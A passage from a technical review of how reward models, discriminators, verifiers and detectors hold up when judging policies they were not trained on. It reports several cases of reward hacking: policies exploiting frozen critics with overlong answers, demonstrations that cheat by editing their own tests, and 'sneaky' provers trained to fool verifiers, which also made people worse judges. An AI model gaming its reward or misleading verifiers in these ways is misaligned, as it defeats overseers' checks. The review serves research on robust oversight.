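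Old comparisons could also have helped because a policy that restarts in each round first writes answers like those from round one, which a reward model trained only on the latest answers has never seen. McKinney and colleagues suspected that a similar lack of poor behaviour in the training data harmed their robot rewards. Here the effect seems to have been small, perhaps because the policy restarted from a fine-tuned language model rather than from random weights.

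Developers can also reuse the old reward models. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all reward models so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights. Averaging the scores or the weights did not clearly improve on using the latest reward model when the models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, using the average or lowest score did nearly as well by the fourth round as pooling the data.

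Results depended heavily on the starting policy. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. When the policy was restarted instead, with the same kind of training data, results improved every round. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave steady improvement but couldn't recover runs that had gone badly wrong. A better reward model may therefore fail to repair a policy damaged by a worse one. One reason is that such a policy's answers have lost variety, so reinforcement learning has few distinct answers to choose between.

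Because of the restarts, each round was also a kind of relearning test. The rewards did better on this test each round, though most of the improvement came in the first three rounds and a small amount of reward hacking remained after the fourth. Iterated training thus widened the region where the reward model was reliable, but in every round its scores still diverged from the labeller's once the policy moved far enough. All the policies derived from one small model, so the experiment doesn't show how the final reward model would score an independently trained policy.

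### Reweighting old comparisons

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) tries to update the reward model for a later checkpoint using only the old labels, because new ones are expensive.

They argue that the best reward model of a given size depends on the policy whose answers it judges, even though the preference labels don't. No reward model can match human preferences on every possible answer, so training makes it accurate on the answers that are common in its data and less accurate on others. Even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy would produce the best approximation for that policy's answers, which is generally not the best one for the current policy's.

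The remedy is importance weighting, a standard statistical method that makes a sample from one distribution stand in for a sample from another. Let π₁ be the policy that wrote the labelled answers and π the current policy. A comparison between a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b gets the weight

w = [π(a) × π(b)] / [π₁(a) × π₁(b)].

If the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to write a, and half as likely to write b, the comparison between them gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Averaged over enough comparisons, the weighted loss equals the loss on fresh comparisons from the current policy.

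Ackermann and colleagues first tested this on a toy problem, in which a policy picks a point in a square and the true reward has many peaks. The reward model, a network with only four hidden units, was accurate for the starting policy but became inaccurate as the policy moved, and the true reward stopped improving. When they reweighted the original data and retrained the reward model at intervals, the policy came close to the best possible reward in three stages.

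Ackermann and colleagues also prove that the reward model's excess loss on the current policy is at most the usual sampling bound times the largest weight. As with the coverage bound, long answers make this weight very large. A comparison of two 106-token answers whose tokens have all become 5% more likely has a weight of about 31,000, so a handful of comparisons would determine the reward model.

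For language models, they therefore capped the ratio at 10 and raised the result to the power 0.001, which removes almost all of the correction. The largest possible weight is 10^0.001, or about 1.002, and a comparison loses half its weight only if the current policy is about 10^301 times less likely than the old one to write that pair of answers.

The full three-stage method still beat ordinary training. The researchers trained policies to summarize online posts and measured how often a large reward model, which had also supplied the training labels, preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary. For a policy with 1 billion parameters, the rate rose from 62.9% with ordinary training to 73.6% with three stages. For one with 6.9 billion, it rose from 64.9% to 79.8%. The gain was smaller on a chatbot task, from 66.1% to 69.5% in the better of two comparisons with ordinary training.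 The three-stage method took about 19% more time.

Reweighting may have contributed little to these gains, because the method also changes the KL penalty. At each stage, it resets the penalty to measure distance from the current policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training reached 59.6%. Changing the penalty but keeping the old reward model gave 67.5%, and the full two-stage method gave 68.6%. That last difference of 1.1 points is smaller than the typical variation between runs, about 3 points. A third stage raised the result to 71.7%, so the new reward models may help more over time. But when Ackermann and colleagues varied the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03, which makes the weights much less uniform, the results showed no clear trend. They reported the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's outputs only for the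 toy problem.

Reweighting also requires knowing how likely the old policy was to write each labelled answer, which rules out most public preference data. And it can't supply examples that the old data lack. If the old policy showed some behaviour in one answer in 1,000, both answers would show it in about one comparison in a million. The summarization dataset had 278,496 comparisons, so it would probably contain no such pair, and no weighting could teach the reward model to tell good examples of that behaviour from bad ones.

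### Reward models from another lineage

A later checkpoint descends from a policy in the reward model's training data, but a policy and a reward model can also have separate histories. Malik and colleagues tested this mismatch by training one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against 17 reward models. The policy is an instruction-following model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. Most of the reward models started from Tulu models, but three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, but different organizations trained them to follow instructions.

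| Reward models | Score on RewardBench 2 | Task average with best-of-16 sampling | Policy's task average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from Tulu models, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three from Tulu models, made deliberately bad with reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from Tulu models, with other training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
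| Three from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

(The third and fourth columns use different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.)

Within the Tulu lineage, the benchmark identified bad reward models but didn't distinguish decent ones from good ones. The policy did as well when trained with a reward model that scored 49.8 as with one that scored 68.7. The Llama reward models had the highest benchmark scores, but the policy hardly improved when trained with them.

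The best-of-16 results make this failure more surprising. The Llama reward models were the best at choosing among 16 drafts from the same Tulu policy, so they could evidently judge its initial answers. The problem therefore arose only when the policy trained on their scores.

Malik and colleagues didn't establish why. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap. In a separate test on 977 prompts, reward models tended to rank the answers of their own starting model, or its relatives, higher than other reward models did. A Llama-derived reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards sounding like Llama, which doesn't help it solve tasks. But this bias was slight, and nobody has shown that it caused the failure.

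They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's data and methods to a model from the policy's own lineage, rather than use that reward model directly. This is a sensible precaution, but the evidence comes from one policy and three mismatched reward models, and other experiments have successfully trained policies with reward models from different lineages.

### Correct rankings with almost equal scores

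A reward model can also train a policy poorly because its scores for that policy's answers are too close together. Reinforcement learning compares a policy's answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. If the answers the policy tends to write all get almost the same score, each update is tiny, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures this spread with reward variance, the variance of the scores across a policy's answers to one prompt.

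The paper proves that the minimum time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least in inverse proportion to the cube root of the reward variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times longer. Since the variance depends on what the policy tends to write, the same reward model can work well for training one policy and poorly for training another.

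In the following invented example, A is the best of four answers and D the worst. Both reward models rank all four correctly.

| Answer | Reward model X | Reward model Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A weak policy writes C half the time and D half the time. X's rewards for these answers differ by 0.80, a variance of 0.16, while Y's differ by only 0.01, a variance of 0.000025. With simple policy-gradient training and no KL penalty, the weak policy would take 80 times as long to learn to prefer C with Y as with X. For a strong policy that writes A and B equally often, training would take 80 times as long with X as with Y. Both reward models would score 100% for accuracy on both policies.

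A KL penalty makes the difference permanent. With a penalty of strength 0.05, the weak policy's optimum is to write C almost every time under X but only 55% of the time under Y, because Y's gain of 0.01 is too small to outweigh the penalty for moving further from the starting point.

Some algorithms, such as GRPO, rescale the scores for each prompt to a standard spread. That would solve the problem in this example, but real reward models make small errors, which rescaling also magnifies.

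One of the paper's experiments took a perfectly accurate reward model and shrank its scores by a factor of 1,000 on half of the training prompts. Every ranking stayed the same, but a policy with 2.8 billion parameters improved more slowly with this reward model than with others that ranked only about two-thirds of its answer pairs correctly. Across the reward models in this experiment, the correlation between reward variance and the policy's true improvement was 0.83. It was only 0.26 to 0.41 in three variations, so variance alone is a rather weak predictor. Accuracy still matters, because a policy trained on widely spread but wrong scores will quickly learn the wrong behavior.

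The same experiment shows how much accuracy depends on whose answers people label. The training data came from the policy itself, from a public collection of other models' answers, or from both:

| Share of training prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Reward variance for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
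| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |

A reward model trained on an even mixture of answers was almost as accurate on each kind of answer as one trained on that kind alone. A developer who expects to reuse a reward model can therefore include other models' answers in its training data with little loss of accuracy.

The paper then tested whether different policies need different reward models by training three small policies with each of four public reward models. The table shows the gain in true reward, measured by a separate, stronger reward model and averaged over three runs.

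| Policy | GRM built on Gemma 2 | GRM built on Llama 3.2 | Tulu 2 reward model | RM-Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | **0.176** | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned by the researchers | 0.280 | 0.278 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.105 | **0.124** | 0.097 | 0.101 |

Of the four reward models, Tulu 2 was the best for training one Llama policy and the worst for training the other, so no single ranking would be right for all three policies. With GRPO, the four produced nearly equal gains for the fine-tuned Llama policy, but gains for Pythia still varied widely, from 0.067 to 0.131.

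All four reward models improved Pythia, although none of them shares a lineage with it. This limits what one can conclude from the Tulu experiment. A mismatch in lineage is a warning sign, but it doesn't always prevent training from working.

A developer can check for low variance and low accuracy before training. The paper did so by drawing ten answers from the policy for each of 500 prompts and scoring them all. Measuring variance requires only the scores, but measuring accuracy also requires labels for at least some pairs. Neither check shows what will happen once training changes the policy.

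### A reward model trained on many policies

If a critic judges other policies poorly because it was trained on data from too few of them, one remedy is to train it on data from many. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this with POLAR in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. Their reward model scores a candidate answer by comparing it with a reference answer to the same prompt.

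Training has two stages. The first uses no human labels. From a pool of language models with varied designs and sizes, the method picks two at random for each prompt. One writes two answers, A₁ and A₂, and the other writes B. With A₁ as the reference, the reward model learns to score A₂ above B by minimizing

loss = −log σ( r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A₁, A₂) is the score of A₂ when A₁ is the reference. The loss is 0.20 if A₂ scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, and 1.70 if the scores are swapped. The reward model thus learns to recognize whether two answers have the same source.

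In the second stage, one policy generates three answers to a prompt and people rank them. The best answer becomes the reference, and the same loss trains the reward model to score the second-best above the worst. Because all three answers come from the same policy, the reward model can't get the order right by detecting which policy produced each one.

The first stage resembles discriminator training, but the reference is now an input and the negative examples come from many policies. With a large pool, the ideal score is roughly the logarithm of a ratio: how likely the candidate is if it came from the same policy as the reference, divided by how likely it is if it came from another policy in the pool. Suppose that 10 of 100 policies always end with a summary and the others never do. If the reference ends with a summary, so will every other answer from the same policy, but only 9 of the 99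 other policies write one. A summary at the end of the candidate then adds log 11, or about 2.4, to its score, regardless of the summary's quality. The critic now depends on the pool instead of on one partner. The human rankings have to turn its measure of similarity into a measure of quality.

Dou and colleagues trained versions with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters and compared them with five conventional reward models. The accuracy test measured how often each model picked the second-best answer to a question over the third-best, with the best answer supplied as a reference. The conventional models were not designed to use a reference, so the researchers tested them with and without one and reported the better result. The 7B version was right 81.0% of the time on science and technology questions, against 54.8% for the best conventional model, and 85.5% against 57.9% on creative writing.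 Averaged over all tasks, it beat a conventional reward model with 72 billion parameters by 5.8 points.

They then trained four policies on each reward model's scores and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks:

| Policy | Before training | With the 72B conventional reward model | With POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.5 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 49.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
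| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.5 | 67.2 | 70.5 |

POLAR's lead over the 72B model was largest for the Llama policy, at 6.7 points, compared with 2.7 for the InternLM policy. POLAR started from an InternLM model, so a lineage effect like the one in the Tulu experiment should have favoured the InternLM policy. This result is the best evidence so far that one reward model can train policies from several lineages.

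Part of the benefit comes from the reference answers, which POLAR needs for every training prompt. The InternLM policy started at 56.4 and reached 59.7 when trained with a 7B reward model that had neither references nor the first training stage. Adding references raised the score to 60.8, and adding the first stage, which uses the outputs of many policies, raised it to 63.2. The first stage therefore contributed about 2.4 points of the total gain of 6.7. Fine-tuning the policy directly on the reference answers left its score unchanged, so the gain didn't come simply from copying them.

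Without the first stage, the reward models were still competitive in the accuracy test but clearly worse for training policies. The 1.8B and 7B versions of POLAR were about equally accurate, but most of the policies performed better when trained with the 7B version.

These tests don't isolate the effect of an unseen policy, because none of the comparisons separates policies inside the pool from policies outside it. Dou and colleagues removed overlaps between their accuracy tests and the training data, but the same language models could still have written answers for both. The training runs are stronger evidence. A policy changes as it trains, so POLAR had to score checkpoints that did not exist when its own training ended, though those checkpoints may have descended from models in the pool.

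A direct test would be to remove every model of one family from the pool, train a second reward model on the rest, and compare the two reward models on that family's answers. If the second did almost as well as the first, the reward model would have learned something that carries over to new policies. If it did much worse, developers would need to add each new model family to the pool before relying on the scores.

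## Discriminators and verifiers co-trained with language models

Unlike POLAR, which learned from the outputs of many policies, a critic co-trained with a language model usually learns from only one, and developers rarely test it on any other. One example is the discriminator in generative adversarial distillation, the method Chi and colleagues used to make small models imitate GPT-5-Chat.

### The game between student and discriminator

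The discriminator reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score D. If t is GPT-5-Chat's response to a prompt and s is the student's, the discriminator's loss has the same form as POLAR's:

−log σ(D(t) − D(s)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which treats σ(D(t) − D(s)) as the probability that t beats s, so the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. The discriminator is trained to lower the loss, while the student is trained to raise D(s), which increases it.

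The student generates eight responses to each prompt and trains with GRPO, so it learns only from score differences among those eight. Even if all eight are poor, training reinforces the higher-scoring ones.

The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer for the score. The student and discriminator each warm up for one pass through the data, then train against each other for two more. With both warm-ups, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with GPT-4o as the judge. Without the student's warm-up it scored 49.7, and without the discriminator's it scored 49.0, about the same as a student that only imitated GPT-5-Chat's text (49.2).

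When Chi and colleagues paired a 3B student with a 7B discriminator instead of a 3B one, the student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.8. They conclude that the two models need to be evenly matched. The best discriminator for training a student may therefore be smaller than the one a developer would choose for judging other models.

### The frozen discriminator and a missing experiment

Chi and colleagues trained a discriminator for two passes on the outputs of a single fixed student, then froze it. The student that exploited the frozen discriminator did so with responses that reached 1,300 tokens, whereas GPT-5-Chat's responses to the test prompts average 329.

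Co-training prevented this runaway growth but didn't completely remove the bias towards length. On the same test prompts, the five co-trained students averaged 372 to 439 tokens, 13–33% more than GPT-5-Chat and also more than the same models before training. Students that only imitated GPT-5-Chat's text averaged 318 to 329. Length is an easy feature for a discriminator to use, yet training against these discriminators didn't bring the students' response lengths down to GPT-5-Chat's. Chi and colleagues also chose which checkpoints to evaluate partly by whether the responses had an acceptable length.

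The comparison shows that a discriminator trained on one fixed student is a poor reward for further training. Chi and colleagues didn't freeze the final co-trained discriminator and train a new student on it, so we don't know how well it would work as a reward. Persistent-negative distillation, which adds replay to the same game, doesn't test this either.

The final discriminator could do better than the one that failed, since it has trained on the student's outputs at hundreds of stages, possibly including early attempts to score well with long answers. But its most recent training examples came from a student that already resembled GPT-5-Chat, so it may no longer detect cruder faults and could do worse. A small simulation by Chi and colleagues suggests another weakness. The teacher produced several clusters of outputs, but the student could represent only one, and adversarial training made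 it concentrate on outputs it could represent. A discriminator trained against such a student gets few bad examples from the other clusters, so it may overrate a new student's poor outputs in those clusters.

The models Chi and colleagues trained would be enough to test whether a discriminator can judge other policies. They trained three Qwen2.5 students and two Llama 3 students on GPT-5-Chat's responses, each with its own discriminator. Each final discriminator could score all five students' responses, then serve as a frozen reward for a newly warmed-up copy of each student. Comparing the final discriminators with ones frozen right after the warm-up would show how much the adversarial training had added.

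### Demonstrations, correctness checks and reference answers

In generative adversarial distillation, GPT-5-Chat's responses are the only standard that stays fixed as the student changes. Other methods add a second one.

Damani and colleagues add a correctness check. Their policy's reward is the discriminator's estimate that an output came from the demonstrations, or 0 if the output fails the check. On a bug-fixing task with human demonstrations, this raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping the edits about as small as those of human programmers. A policy rewarded only for passing the tests tended to rewrite whole programs. With the discriminator alone as the reward, accuracy didn't improve, so the discriminator had apparently learned to recognize what human fixes look like but not whether they work.

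The discriminator trains only on outputs that pass the check, because its score doesn't affect outputs that fail. A developer who reuses the discriminator also has to keep the check, because otherwise the discriminator would have to score failed outputs, which it never trained on.

Even with the check, the saved discriminator could encourage cheating. In the arithmetic task where the model could edit its own tests, the demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated. If half of the policy's passing outputs cheat, an ideal discriminator gives a cheating output 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and an honest one 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64, so training discourages cheating. Once only 1% of the policy's passing outputs cheat, the ideal scores become 0.91 and 0.48, so a discriminator frozen at that point would train a new policy to cheat.

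The actual discriminator may not have reached this state, because half of its negative examples were a random sample of all passing outputs so far, including those from when cheating was common. By the same formula, it scores honest outputs above cheating ones only if more than 10% of its negative examples are cheating outputs.

Damani and colleagues also found that when the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Training was steadier when they instead gave the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone.

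*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) combines a co-trained discriminator with frozen critics. The policy plays chords to a live melody without knowing what comes next. The frozen critics reward chords that suit the melody, but a policy trained on them alone repeated a few safe chords. The discriminator compares the policy's chord sequences with those in real songs. Adding the discriminator raised a measure of the number of distinct chord patterns from 20.8 to 26.6, close to the 27.9 of real songs. The chords also fitted the melody slightly better.

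This discriminator rarely changed. For the first 200 policy updates, it trained once every five updates. After that, it trained only when the policy's recent outputs averaged a reward above 1.0, which is the reward for an output the discriminator assigns about a 63% probability of being real. It trained 67 times during 1,000 policy updates, and only 27 of those came in the last 800. A critic can therefore stay frozen for a while, as long as it resumes training when the policy's scores rise too far.

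Wu and colleagues' discriminator receives only the chords, so it can judge whether they form a natural sequence but not whether they suit the melody. Training with a version that received both led to less varied output, perhaps because the discriminator memorized particular pairs of melody and chords.

### Cooper's comparison of frozen and updated critics

Reference answers provide another fixed standard. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, trained a reward model that reads a mathematics problem, its reference answer and a proposed solution, and estimates whether the solution is correct. It first learned from 58,700 labelled solutions by 11 language models. During co-training, each step works as follows:

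1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model scores them.
2. The policy trains on those scores.
3. A rule-based checker finds a correct solution among the 16, and a language model rewrites it so that it ends in a wrong answer.
4. The reward model trains to score the original above the rewritten version.

The checker is a good source of positive examples because the solutions it accepts are usually correct, though it misses many correct ones. In a test, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct (96%), but it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct solutions (63%).

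Hong and colleagues compared the updated reward model with a frozen copy and with the rule-based checker alone. The table shows the policy's average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems:

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5 1.5B policy | Llama 3.2 1B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
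| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(These are averages of the five reported scores. For the frozen reward model with the Qwen policy, the paper prints 38.9%, which doesn't match its own figures.)

With the frozen reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy collapsed around step 120 while its reward rose to nearly 1, whereas the reward stayed around 0.5 with the updated model. Updating the reward model prevented the collapse, but the resulting policies were only half a percentage point better than those trained with the checker alone.

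Hong and colleagues suggest that updating the reward model removes its weaknesses before the policy can exploit them. But the reward model never trains on the policy's own wrong solutions, so it can't learn the policy's latest exploits from examples. Repeated training on comparing a final answer with the reference may be enough to remove the weaknesses.

The reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark of labelled solutions stayed near 89.7% throughout co-training, so it didn't get worse at judging solutions from outside the run. But this isn't evidence that a new policy could safely train on it, because the frozen reward model had scored 89.4% on the same benchmark and the policies trained on it still collapsed.

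Only two of these four projects compared an updated critic with a frozen one, and none trained a new policy on the finished critic:

| Project | Fixed standard | Comparison with a frozen critic | Finished critic tested on other policies' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | GPT-5-Chat's responses | Student exploited the frozen critic after about 300 steps | No |
| Damani and colleagues | Demonstrations and a correctness check | None | No |
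| Wu and colleagues | Real songs and frozen critics of harmony | None; the comparison was with no discriminator | No |
| Hong and colleagues | Reference answers and a rule-based checker | Policy exploited the frozen critic around step 120 | Only on a fixed benchmark |

### Critics that score individual steps

Updating also matters for critics that score each step of a solution. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (PRIME), trained such a critic using only labels for whether final answers were correct. They compared a version that kept training on the policy's latest solutions with a frozen version that had started with more data. The frozen critic was more accurate at first, but as the policy trained, its accuracy on the policy's solutions fell while the updated critic's rose.

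The policy was training on the critic's scores, so unfamiliar solutions and exploitation of the critic could both have contributed to the fall. By contrast, Li and colleagues' value function showed no downward trend when a copy of its partner policy trained on true labels. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but they suggest that optimizing against a frozen critic does more damage than ordinary changes in the policy.

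*RL Tango* (Zha, Gao and colleagues, 2025) co-trains a model that solves mathematics problems with a verifier that writes a judgement of each step. Training rewards the verifier only for reaching the right overall verdict, so nobody has to label the steps. Zha and colleagues then tested the verifier on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people have marked the first error in solutions by a range of language models, and it did better than other verifiers of similar size. Co-training with one policy therefore doesn't prevent a verifier from finding other models' mistakes, though this test doesn't put the verifier under optimization pressure.

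*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) describes AgentPRM. In each round, AgentPRM uses rollouts by the current policy to label steps, so its critic is a value function for that policy. The next policy trains on the critic's scores. A critic saved from an early round therefore estimates how well that round's policy would do from each step.

### When one network is both policy and critic

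Critic and policy can even be the same network. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The trained model π still defines a score for any answer y to a prompt x:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)),

where π₀ is the model before training and β is a constant. An answer scores high if training has made it more likely. Researchers call this an implicit reward model. Every update changes the policy and the critic together.

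Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and separate reward models on the same preference data, starting from the same language models. On new examples from the training dataset, neither kind was consistently better. On other datasets, the separate reward model was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons. Across five kinds of distribution shift, the implicit reward model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

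One test changed only the source of the answers. The reward models, built on Gemma 2B, judged answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct and by a version of Llama 3 8B with further preference training. The implicit reward model was less accurate than the separate reward model on both sets of answers. But after training on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, it was about one percentage point more accurate on two of the five outside datasets.

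The difference also affected training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward model to label a policy's new answers for two further rounds of DPO. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 reached 13.9% with the separate reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

### Why implicit reward models depend on wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, argue that implicit reward models rely too much on the particular tokens in an answer. The reason is easiest to see when every answer is one token long. A language model gives token v the probability exp(u_v · h)/Z, where h is the network's internal representation of the prompt, u_v is a list of numbers belonging to token v, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that training teaches the model to prefer "Yes" to "No". It does this by raising

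log π(Yes) − log π(No) = (u_Yes − u_No) · h.

Z cancels out, so if h stays fixed, training changes only the numbers for "Yes" and "No". The probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" can still change through Z, but by the same factor, so the two answers get the same implicit reward. The implicit reward model can't rank one above the other, however long it trains. Razin and colleagues prove this for all pairs of one-token answers absent from the training data.

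A separate reward model computes its score from a representation of the prompt and answer together. If "Sure" and "Yes" have similar representations, raising the score of one also raises the score of the other. Razin and colleagues prove that such a model can generalize to unseen tokens if the representations are organized well enough.

Longer answers can make the problem worse. At each position, making one token more likely takes probability away from the alternatives, which often mean much the same. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over those that disagreed. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the separate reward models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. That is far below chance, so training had pushed the paraphrases'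 scores in the wrong direction.

The effect was smaller with ordinary chat data. The table gives the average accuracy of reward models built on six language models and trained on a dataset of general chat:

| Test answers | Separate reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| From the same dataset as the training answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same test answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
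| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

An unseen policy will often give a familiar answer in different words, so the second row is the most relevant to reusing a critic. The third row shows that implicit reward models can do better when the subject changes, though Razin and colleagues leave the reason open.

They also reject the popular alternative explanation that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They prove that such a model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while its total probability of answering correctly grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If δ/β is 2 and the model initially answers correctly one time in a billion, it can reach that margin while answering correctly no more than about seven times in a billion.

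An experiment's results are consistent with the proof. The task was to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Implicit reward models ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for separate reward models, but the implicit models never produced a correct route.

### Verifiers trained against misleading provers

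Most co-trained critics can learn from misleading outputs only when the policy happens to find some, but prover-verifier games produce them deliberately. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version in which a powerful prover sends a message supporting an answer, and a weaker verifier must decide which answer is correct. The prover is rewarded for persuading the verifier, whether or not the answer is true.

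In one of their tasks, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a plus sign, but it sees only a small patch chosen by the prover. The prover can point to a plus sign if there is one, but no patch will show one if there isn't. No prover can therefore trick a verifier that accepts only a visible plus sign into a false positive. The minimax guarantee is vacuous when a policy can imitate the reference perfectly, but it is useful here because a false claim has no valid evidence.

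The order of play affects whether the verifier ends up reliable. If the verifier must commit to a rule before the prover looks for the most persuasive message against it, the verifier does best with a rule that no message can fool. If the prover moves first, it can send messages that carry no information, and the verifier's best response is to ignore them. Neither can then do better by changing its strategy. Anil and colleagues analysed several such variants and identified those whose equilibria have a reliable verifier.

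After training, they also froze the verifier and optimized the prover's messages directly to convince it, a test that is missing for generative adversarial distillation. The verifier still gave reliable answers. This is strong evidence that co-training can produce a reusable critic, but the tasks were small, and each had evidence that is easy to check.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They used school mathematics problems, whose final answers a program can check. In each round, a small verifier learns to predict whether solutions are correct. A larger model then trains against the frozen verifier in two roles. It earns reward as a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and as a "sneaky" prover for incorrect ones that the verifier scores highly. The solutions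 from both roles become training data for the next verifier.

Each round therefore tests the latest verifier against a prover optimized to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues found that verifiers became more robust to such attacks over the rounds, while the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time to check solutions judged the helpful prover's work more accurately as training went on. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's work, so a model trained to mislead a small verifier may also become better at misleading people.

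The increase in robustness shows that the verifiers learned to catch more than the previous round's tricks. It is weaker evidence of how they would perform against an independently trained prover, because the sneaky provers came from the same training procedure. KataGo also learned to beat the adversaries from every earlier round, yet lost most games to a separately trained one. A comparable test for a language-model verifier would freeze the final version and train sneaky provers against it, using several other base models, different training methods and more computing power than the original provers had.

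## Monitors and detectors applied to newer models

Developers usually build a monitor from one model's behaviour and keep using it after a newer model replaces that one. Few monitors are trained in alternation with the model they monitor, but each new release is still an unseen policy for them. The longest record of transfer to new models comes from detectors of generated images, which researchers have tested on unfamiliar generators for years.

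### From GANs to diffusion models

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained an ordinary image classifier on 720,000 pictures, half of them real photographs and half generated by a single GAN design, ProGAN. They tested the classifier on images from ten other generators and measured its average precision, which is 100% if every generated image scores above every real one and about 50% if the scores are random.

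The detector reached 98.5% on StyleGAN, 98.1% on GauGAN and 88.2% on BigGAN. It also reached 98.9% and 99.5% on two generators trained without a discriminator. It did much worse on a model that sharpens low-resolution photographs (63.9%) and on a face-swapping program (66.3%).

Randomly blurring and compressing the training images improved detection for most generators. Without this step, average precision on GauGAN was only 67.0%. But images from the sharpening model and the face-swapping program were easier to detect without it, probably because blurring hides the fine detail that distinguishes them from real images. Wang and colleagues suggested that the generators of the time shared systematic flaws.

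Diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise, did not share those flaws. Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, tested the ProGAN-trained detector on them and on DALL-E:

| Generator | Real images classified as real | Generated images classified as generated |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.6% | 62.9% |
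| GauGAN | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| Latent diffusion | 99.6% | 3.1% |
| Guided diffusion | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| DALL-E | 99.6% | 4.9% |

The detector raised almost no false alarms on any of them, so a developer who checked only for false alarms would have thought it worked perfectly. A good ranking isn't enough either, because in the GAN rows the detector ranked the images well but still missed about 40% of them at its fixed cut-off.

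Ojha and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to a regular pattern in the fine detail of GAN images, which the classifier can use to separate them from photographs. It therefore does not need to learn what real photographs have in common, and it labels images without the pattern as real. Training did not constrain how the classifier scored diffusion images, and in this case it scored them as real.

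They instead used features from CLIP's image encoder, which had been trained to match 400 million images with their captions, not to detect fakes. They kept the encoder frozen. One version of the detector labels a new image fake if its nearest neighbor in CLIP's feature space is a ProGAN image, and real if it is a photograph. The other trains a single layer of a few hundred weights on the features. On unseen diffusion models and DALL-E, the first version raised accuracy by 25.9 percentage points and the second by 23.4.

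CLIP's features describe many properties of an image, including some that don't help to recognize ProGAN images. A network trained only on ProGAN could ignore those properties, even if they would help to detect images from a later generator. However, the encoder has to be trained on a large and varied collection of images, as one trained on ImageNet did not work.

### Generators from 2025 and 2026

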